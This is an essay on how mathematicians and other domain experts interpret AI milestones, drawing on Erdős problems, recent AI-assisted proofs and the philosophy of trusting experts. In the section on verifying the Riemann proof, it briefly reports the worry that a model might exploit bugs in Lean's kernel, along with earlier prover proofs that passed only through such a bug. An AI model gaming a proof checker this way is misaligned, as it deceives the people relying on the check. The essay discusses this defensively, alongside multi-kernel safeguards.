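# Trusted domain experts as interpreters of AI milestones

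## AI milestones and the scientists asked to explain them

When an AI company announces that one of its models has proved a theorem or made a discovery, most people rely on a few scientists outside the company to assess the result. In January 2026, for example, news spread that GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had solved Erdős problem 281, one of more than a thousand questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, celebrated with a post about the "wild year" ahead, which Blockchain News dated to 18 January and relayed to cryptocurrency investors. Hardly anyone in that audience could judge the proof, but they could read the opinion of Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and arguably the best-known mathematician alive. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open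 problem, as The Decoder reported, and also warned that successes spread widely while failures are rarely published. Soon afterwards, someone on the Erdős problems forum found an older solution.

An AI milestone is a result by an AI system that somebody presents as showing a new level of ability. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, and it usually covers much more than the result offered as evidence for it. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 281 might be cited as evidence that AI can now do research mathematics unaided, but that claim covers many questions that nobody has yet tried on an AI system.

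A domain expert specializes in the field of the result and need not know how to build an AI system. The expert becomes an interpreter when other people rely on their reading of a milestone. Nobody appointed Tao to this role, but by the spring of 2026 Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* was calling him "a prominent scorekeeper" for AI in mathematics. AI researchers know how companies train models and where models tend to fail, but they may not be able to follow a proof in number theory. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events and build a track record as those events occur or fail to occur. Journalists report an expert's judgement to the public and can seldom check it themselves.

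Some people fit more than one of these categories. Thomas Bloom, a working mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, and reporters often quote him. He has also designed a test of AI systems with Epoch AI, an evaluation body (an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their systems or reviews claims about them).

### Verification and interpretation

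Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, while interpreting it means judging its worth and what it shows about the system that produced it. The difference was easy to see in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he believed possible. OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof's correctness and importance in that paper.

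The proof held up, but opinions differed on what it showed, and further checking of the proof would not settle which was right. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, took it as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas". OpenAI included his remark in its announcement, and Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) repeated it. An article from the Mathematical Association of America said that the model worked with ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored, and that its advantage lay in supposing that Erdős was wrong and pushing known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The article added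 that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the verification. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a formal proof, which is a proof precise enough for software to check every step. As the mathematician Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results already in the system. This is a far stricter test than asking a second language model whether the argument looks convincing. People must still confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the intended theorem.

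Even the best mathematicians can easily make mistakes of that kind. The start-up Harmonic ran its Lean-based system, Aristotle, on several chapters of a textbook that Tao had written in Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each.

### The questions a milestone raises

Lean mainly helps answer the first of these questions. Answering the others requires someone who knows the field, the record of what the system did, or both.

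- Is the result correct?
- Is it the problem people meant?
- Is it new?
- How hard was it?
- How much did people contribute?
- How often did the system fail?
- What does it show about other tasks?

Mathematicians have had a lot of practice with this list through the Erdős problems. Erdős, who died in 1996, spent much of his life travelling between colleagues and posing questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize of between $10 and several thousand dollars. Bloom began collecting the problems in early 2023, at first for his own use. By the autumn of 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, of which 652 remained unsolved. Epoch AI cautions that the shared name wrongly suggests a uniform standard, like that of the Millennium Prize Problems, when some of the problems are famous and many never attracted much attention. A problem may be labelled "open" only because somebody looked for a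 published solution and did not find one, rather than because generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős problem 333. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

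Ten days later Barreto returned with problem 728, and this time the forum went through nearly the whole list. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! exactly (5!, or 5 factorial, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. On 4 January Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument and Aristotle had turned it into a formal proof in Lean, so its correctness was hardly in question. But Erdős had stated the problem vaguely, and without further restrictions it has trivial answers in which a and b are very large. Forum participants agreed on what Erdős must have meant and classed Barreto's proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof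 of that too.

A dispute over credit followed. Some participants thought that the second proof relied on a human observation, which would have undermined the claim that the AI had worked alone. Barreto explained that it did not, and Tao vouched for him, which in Sothanaphan's words "helped in cementing the consensus". A user called KoishiChan, who had a record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none. Forum participants also wrote to Carl Pomerance, an expert on closely related questions. He replied on 11 January that a small change to his own earlier argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up.

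So the solution was new, but only just. Tao had already written that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", noted that similar results by similar methods existed, and suggested that the faulty original statement helped explain why nobody had published a solution before. This is a judgement about the problem's difficulty, which a formal proof does not contain. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within the week, and participants then noticed that modified versions of the same argument would work for both. This is decent evidence that the method works on closely related problems, but almost no evidence that it works on distant ones. Bloom told Physics World in May that, to the best of his knowledge, AI had not done "anything interesting in category theory", a much more abstract branch of mathematics.

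### Milestones and benchmarks

The story of problem 728 does not show how often the system failed. Working that out requires the total number of problems the system was given, which has to come from whoever ran it. The available success rates are low. The Decoder reported that a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of one to two per cent in January 2026, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind described running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked "open", which yielded four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones. Of the 200 candidate solutions that people graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on automatic translation into Lean, cites that figure as a reason to want formal proofs.

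A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which an evaluator runs several AI systems under the same conditions and counts the successes, so the number of attempts is known. The evaluator chooses the tasks before anyone knows the outcome, whereas a company announcing a milestone chooses what to announce after seeing the results.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom applied this to the Erdős problems. Bloom picked 68 that were open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then worked on them alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to answer in Lean. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or about two problems. Epoch AI (2026) also keeps a list of every problem in the set that anyone has solved since August, with or without AI and at any price, and that list now has 17. Both figures are sound, but a reader who saw only the announcements would get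 a very different picture from one who saw only the benchmark.

Benchmark results also need expert interpretation. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the scores did not necessarily mean much for research. That caution was reasonable but soon outdated. The following February, in a challenge called First Proof, models solved more than half of ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to appear in training data.

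The main mathematical milestones since then and their dates are:

- July 2025: AI models reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 4–6 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solve Erdős problem 728.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that an internal model has disproved the unit distance conjecture.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can yield infinite speeds.
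- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 mathematical manuscripts.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude.
- 4 December 2026: OpenAI's papers of this date disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question about the shape of four-dimensional spaces.

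### Why mathematics has the most visible interpreters

Mathematical results can be checked quickly. On a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, Alpöge posted an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. Others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Independent mathematicians took a day to check the Riemann proof. An expert commenting on such a result can therefore discuss what it means without first having to settle whether it is true. A biologist faced with a claimed discovery often has to wait for laboratory work.

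Checking a proof is different from reading it, however, and very few people can read these proofs. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Bloom complains of shorter AI-written papers, of 100 to 200 pages, that "no human is going to read". Price, whose prompts produced some of the better-known Erdős solutions, says he lacks the mathematics to verify them himself. Tao describes a move from proof scarcity to "an era of proof abundance", in which proofs are generated faster than they are verified or digested, his term for the work of understanding them. The public therefore depends heavily on the few people who understand these proofs, since even the person who obtained one may not.

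The field also has well-known figures who think aloud in public. Tao posts on an open social network, and the argument over problem 728 took place on a public forum. The day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the long-running specialist blog Computational Complexity, called the result "an incredible accomplishment" and said in the same paragraph that its author was "still trying to understand what happened", an admission that a press release would not contain.

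A mathematician also explained the Poincaré result within a day. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had given two proofs, one of which followed a programme that Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician. Only the other proof had a Lean version, so Morrison cheerfully remarked of the one built on Morrison's own ideas, "maybe it is nonsense!" The Lean proof covers a single counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explained this distinction to general readers the same day. Morrison was well placed to explain the result because it grew out of Morrison's own work, which also gave Morrison cause to be pleased by it, as will often happen in a specialised field.

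## When a non-expert has good reason to trust an expert

Most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem have not read any of the proof and could not follow it. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs can be rational. If an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert does, then the layperson has good reason to believe the claim too, even without any of the expert's evidence.

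A layperson's reasons for trusting an expert, such as that the expert has the right training and has done the work, are not evidence for the claim itself. A proof does not become stronger because a newspaper reader hears that a mathematician has checked it. A chain of people who rely on one another must therefore end with somebody who holds the evidence or, in the Riemann case, with a computer. There, the reader relies on a reporter, who relies on a mathematician, who relies on Lean's check, so the reader's belief is no more reliable than that check.

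The alternative to trusting experts is to think for yourself, which Hardwig considers a romantic ideal. Nobody has the time or talent to check more than a few things, and a person who refused to rely on anyone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists have to rely on each other too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

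A layperson may still refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is giving way to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because laypeople cannot test a biased expert's argument themselves. When even the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

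### Trusted and trustworthy experts

An expert is trusted if people accept what they say, and trustworthy if they deserve that trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) similarly distinguishes reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, from objective experts, who have a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it.

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Studies by medical researchers did not find the promised effects, so the public's trust in him on this subject was misplaced. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, adds that vitamin manufacturers funded the campaign and profited greatly from it.

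When fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave there, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) treats the farmers as full experts who merely lacked certificates.

### Five kinds of evidence

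Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and does not know enough to decide who is right. Five kinds of evidence might help the novice tell someone like Pauling from a real authority: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

A novice usually cannot judge experts' arguments directly, because only specialists can tell whether the premises are true. But the novice can watch the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a practised debater can easily look better informed than a more knowledgeable opponent. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also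 good at debating.

Goldman argues that agreement among experts adds evidence only if their views are at least partly independent. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however reliable the guru may be.

A little probability theory shows why. Let H be a claim such as "this proof contains a new idea", and suppose that a novice considers H as likely to be true as false. Expert X endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement is then four times as likely if H is true, so the novice should raise the probability of H from 50% to 80%. Now expert Y endorses H as well. The strength of the combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

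- P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)
- P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as good a judge as X and works independently, both ratios are 4, their product is 16, and the probability of H rises to about 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

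Nine mathematicians who each work through a proof give a novice far more reason to trust it than nine who have only read Tao's post about it. An expert who starts from a colleague's reasoning can also add support by looking for errors the colleague missed. But a novice may not be able to tell whether experts have checked the reasoning or just accepted it. Levy points out that scientists rely on one another all the time, and that it takes knowledge of a field to say how much reliance is too much. A novice is therefore poorly placed to refute climate contrarians who dismiss a genuine consensus as groupthink.

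Degrees, prizes and professorships show that established members of a field consider somebody competent by the field's own standards. This is weak evidence of expertise if those standards are bad. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that credentials were common in the mental health profession but expertise was doubtful. Credentials also cover only one subject, so Linus Pauling's excellent credentials in chemistry were not a good reason to trust his claims about vitamin C.

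Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies prefer to fund studies of promising drugs, but it still gives a novice good reason to be wary. It is much harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its findings to outsiders when funding is at stake. Agreement among experts and appraisals of them offer no protection against such a bias, because both come from inside the field.

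Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers when they are given can still check some of them later, because some answers become obvious with time. In 2000, for example, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that the rest of us do not. But a novice can seldom find such a record when it matters, and a record only covers the kind of question the expert has been tested on, so thirty years of being right about proofs does not establish a record on AI.

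Levy accepts that these are the right kinds of evidence and that people do use them, but denies that they can help a novice who has no idea whom to trust. In Levy's view, people use this evidence to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so a person who starts with bad sources will tend to acquire more of them. This is a serious problem for public debate about the climate, but less serious for the correctness of a proof, where there is little dispute about whom to ask. It is much less clear who the experts are on what a proof shows about an AI system.

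### Expertise in one field and in two

The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do research in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do it. Sociologists who study a science usually aim for interactional expertise. After enough time among physicists who search for gravitational waves, they can follow the arguments and ask good questions, but they rarely contribute to the physics. Anyone who translates between two fields needs at least interactional expertise in both.

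Collins and Evans say that outside their specialism, scientists have no special authority and belong with the general public. Scientists at some distance from a dispute may even be more certain about it than the specialists, because they learn of it from summaries that leave out most of the doubts.

By this standard, a mathematician who explains what a proof shows about a model needs at least interactional expertise in AI. Proving theorems does not provide that expertise, though some mathematicians presumably have it. Bloom, for instance, has helped design a test of AI systems.

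Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgement on questions in another, where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. Pauling is an easy case, because the line between chemistry and medicine is clear. Ballantyne is more interested in "hybridized questions", which people can answer reliably only by combining evidence or skills from two or more fields. To find out what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, you need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently from geology alone is trespassing, even though the question is partly geological.

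Trespassers can defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne doubts that any of these defenses holds very often, and cites experiments to support the doubt about skills. In one, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, so skills carry over to very similar tasks. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle with the same structure about warfare. Other experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he had added the figures because that is what you do in problems like this.

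None of these subjects was an eminent scientist, and eminent scientists may do better. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they also need a refined sense of whom to defer to. The blog Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, raises a more basic objection by asking who gets to define the boundaries. This objection has some force for AI milestones, because no established discipline owns the question of what a proof shows about the model that wrote it, so AI researchers cannot simply dismiss mathematicians as trespassers.

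### The argument for deferring to an expert on AI

People who quote a famous mathematician on what an AI milestone means rely on something like the following argument, usually without stating it.

1. The expert can judge the result.
2. Whoever can judge the result can judge what it shows about the AI.
3. The expert reports honestly.
4. So the public should adopt the expert's reading.

Premise 1 is usually true in mathematics if the expert works in the relevant area. A great number theorist may not be an authority on four-dimensional spaces. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more pessimistic about experts in general, citing evidence that they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Such biases are a reason for caution when a mathematician calls a result beautiful or important, but they matter much less for judging correctness once Lean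 has checked every step.

Premise 3 needs strengthening because, as Goldman says, interests can distort even sincere opinions. An honest expert who depends on an AI company for payment or access may not notice the effect. Mathematicians have a strong incentive to be careful about proofs, since their colleagues would soon expose a false claim. The incentive is weaker when they talk about the AI system, because their colleagues may know no more about it than they do.

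The conclusion is also too strong. Shankar and the Mathematical Association of America's article gave conflicting accounts of how original the unit distance proof was, so nobody can fully adopt both. A more modest conclusion is that the public should give a lot of weight to the expert's reading, including the expert's doubts, and suspend judgement where equally good experts disagree.

With these repairs, the argument survives. It depends mainly on premise 2, which supplies everything in the conclusion that concerns AI. Without it, the other premises support only deferring to mathematicians about mathematics, which hardly anyone disputes.

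There is a good case for trusting domain experts on capability claims, because many of these claims compare a system with people, such as the claim that it works at the level of a graduate student or can do original research. Someone who has supervised graduate students and done original research is well placed to make that comparison. An AI engineer may be unable to tell whether a correct proof took a new idea or the careful application of old ones. Pomerance, for example, could see how close the AI's solution to problem 728 was to existing work, which made the solution weaker evidence of GPT-5.2 Pro's ability.

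Collins and Evans also describe the "referred expertise" of people who manage large scientific projects. These managers cannot do the work of all the specialists they lead, but they have done research in a related science and know what a real contribution involves. A mathematician might judge a machine's work in a neighbouring field in much the same way.

The case against premise 2 is that the difficulty of a task for people is a guide to what else a *person* can do. Teachers know from long experience that a student who proves a hard theorem can almost certainly prove easier ones and explain the argument at a blackboard. With an AI system, the expert would first want to know how the company trained it and how somebody ran it, including whether the training data contained something close to the solution, how many attempts the system made, and how much people helped. Even the claim that a model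 proved one theorem unaided depends on that last point. A mathematician can't work out any of this from mathematical skill, and an AI researcher outside the company may not know it either.

Collins and Evans describe two public tests from 1984 whose results depended heavily on the set-up. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the test lacked rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and wheels on the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

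In December, two American government agencies crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 filled with a fuel that was supposed to make fires less likely. The aircraft burned spectacularly, and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure. According to experts, however, the crash was more severe than planned, the fire was less severe than it looked, and some passengers could have escaped. In both tests, viewers saw the outcome but could not judge what it meant, because they did not know enough about how the testers had set up the tests or what had gone wrong. Collins and Evans add that the public still seems to have found the board's chairman unconvincing, so people can sometimes tell that a claim is suspect without being able to assess the test behind it.

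*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) also provides a little direct evidence that experts struggle with the AI side. The study followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts knew what good advice looked like, but their limited knowledge of AI caused difficulties when the team asked them to design criteria for evaluating the chatbot. The study covered only one small team, and teaching advice is very different from number theory.

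Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands, because "whoever" allows no exceptions. A weaker version is much more plausible: an expert who can judge a result can also judge some claims about the system, but fewer of those less closely related to the result.

### The chess player in 1997

In 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, a non-expert might have asked a great chess player whether the machine's last move was good and whether the machine would soon write novels.

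Few people could answer the question about the move better than the player. The player can see what it threatens, compare it with similar positions from thousands of games, and say whether a strong human would have found it. None of this requires knowledge of computers. The player also has a long record of good judgement about chess moves, which even a novice can confirm by looking up tournament results.

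Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could not write a sentence. In answering the question about novels, the player might overlook this and reason that the machine must have imagination and foresight because great chess takes both, and that machine-written novels cannot be far off because novelists need the same qualities. This reasoning wrongly assumes that the machine plays well for the same reasons that people do. Any of Deep Blue's programmers could have explained the mistake in a minute, though many programmers could not have said whether the move was good.

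A chess player who replied that no machine would ever write a novel would have been just as far outside their expertise. The example is meant to show only that skill at chess does not settle the question either way, not that experts overrate machines.

However, the player would be well worth hearing on some questions about the machine, such as whether it plays badly in quiet positions or would beat most grandmasters next year. These questions stay close to chess, so the player could make a good attempt at them by studying the machine's games. This is an example of the weaker version of premise 2.

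A defender of mathematicians might reasonably object that the comparison is unfair. Deep Blue only played chess, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro is a general-purpose model that also writes prose and computer code, so its success in mathematics may well be evidence about other tasks. But this objection rests on a fact about how the two systems work, which studying number theory does not teach.

When people say that their skills carry over to another field, Ballantyne sensibly suggests asking for a demonstration. A classical pianist who claims to be able to play jazz in the style of Oscar Peterson without ever having studied it, for example, could give a performance. For an interpreter of AI milestones, the equivalent would be a record of accurate predictions about AI systems.

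Experts without such a record can still say useful things about AI if they have help. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require researchers to trespass outside their fields, and suggests that they not do it alone. A mathematician could check an interpretation with a colleague who knows how the system works, and the colleague could check a guess about the theorem's difficulty with the mathematician.

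Experts can say when they are speaking outside their own field. According to Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes this as a guideline for anyone whose audience might otherwise mistake their remarks for expert testimony. Satta argues that a disclaimer is not enough in a courtroom, and that judges should not let people testify as experts when they are recognizably outside their field. Journalists have no such rule and may well print an expert's remarks without the disclaimer.

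## Judging the result

An expert judging a result has to decide whether it is correct, whether it answers the question people meant, and whether it is new. In mathematics, a computer can now do most of the checking for correctness, but judging whether a result is new can depend on somebody remembering a paper from 1977.

### Is it correct?

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function called zeta. For a number s greater than 1, zeta(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

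On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of more than 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. Experts needed about a day to review it. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) pointed out that a proof this difficult would normally take them months or years to review.

Kevin Buzzard had published instructions eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. He recommended asking four questions about any Lean proof written by AI:

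- Does the statement in the code match the theorem people have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean?

The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before Alpöge released his proof. The statement is that if zeta(s) is zero, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) Specialists had reviewed it many times. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of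 the hypothesis and find out whether it worked. He listed several ways this could go wrong, but thought that people had scrutinized the statement thoroughly by then.

Compiling a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the Riemann proof within hours. According to the log he published as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all 175,187 modules had compiled without error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

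Lean code can compile even if it proves the wrong statement. It can also assume the theorem it is meant to prove, because an author can declare any statement an axiom. Sutherland therefore listed the proof's assumptions and found only the three axioms standard in Lean. Other community members wrote a short file stating the theorem and importing only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

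That leaves bugs in Lean itself. Every Lean proof must pass through a small program called the kernel, and AI models became very good at finding bugs in it during 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to wonder whether a model asked for a hard proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an AI agent do this unless somebody told it to. But something similar had already happened in 2025, when Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese model, worked only because of a bug in an old version of Lean.

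The usual defence is to check a proof with several kernels that different people have written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Each of two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, also comes with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the software that compiles and runs it. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another language, exists mainly to guard against those remaining mistakes, since the two kernels are unlikely to fail in the same way.

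On the day, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one definition in the proof and returned no result, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche, which accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Two slower checks were still running when he updated the page that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which jointly certified the theorem's statement and its proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical output, and Lean's official kernel and several others had accepted the proof.

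Claude was involved in several of these steps. It helped find the proof, it wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The official kernel also accepted the proof, as did nanoda, an older checker from outside Anthropic. Without those results, a sceptic could reasonably object that Anthropic's model had checked its own work. Anyone who still has doubts can download the exported proof and run the checks again.

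The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, provided that the set theory underlying most of mathematics is consistent, but they do not explain why it is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last. All he could say about its strategy was that it seemed to use the full power of several modern branches of number theory.

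Nobody needed the word of Tao or any other famous mathematician to know that the proof was correct. An undergraduate whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can follow Sutherland's instructions and get the same answer as a Fields medallist. Most people will still take somebody's word for it, but they can choose from thousands of people instead of five.

None of the commentators cited here disputed that the proof was correct, but they differed on what it meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis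 with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the model for months. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

They also had to rely on Alpöge for facts that a kernel doesn't check. He said in his announcement that he hadn't released a written version because it was more than 250,000 pages long. TechSpot reported the figure, and Marcus used it as evidence that the proof was inelegant. Three days after the release, Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to read. But Forshaw's article of 4 December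 used the old figure.

### Correctness without a formal proof

A traditional attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis also became public on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft and had written to Vakil. AI clearly helps a great deal with this kind of reading. But finding no mistake in 940 pages is much weaker evidence than a kernel check, and only specialists with months to spare can do the reading properly.

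OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October had a similar problem on a larger scale. The company soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error, one of the most common mistakes in mathematics. None of the three came with a formal proof in Lean, which would have exposed the error.

Physicists seldom have formal proofs, so they usually compare an AI system's answer with an expert's. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had first marked several of those answers wrong, but when they looked again, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

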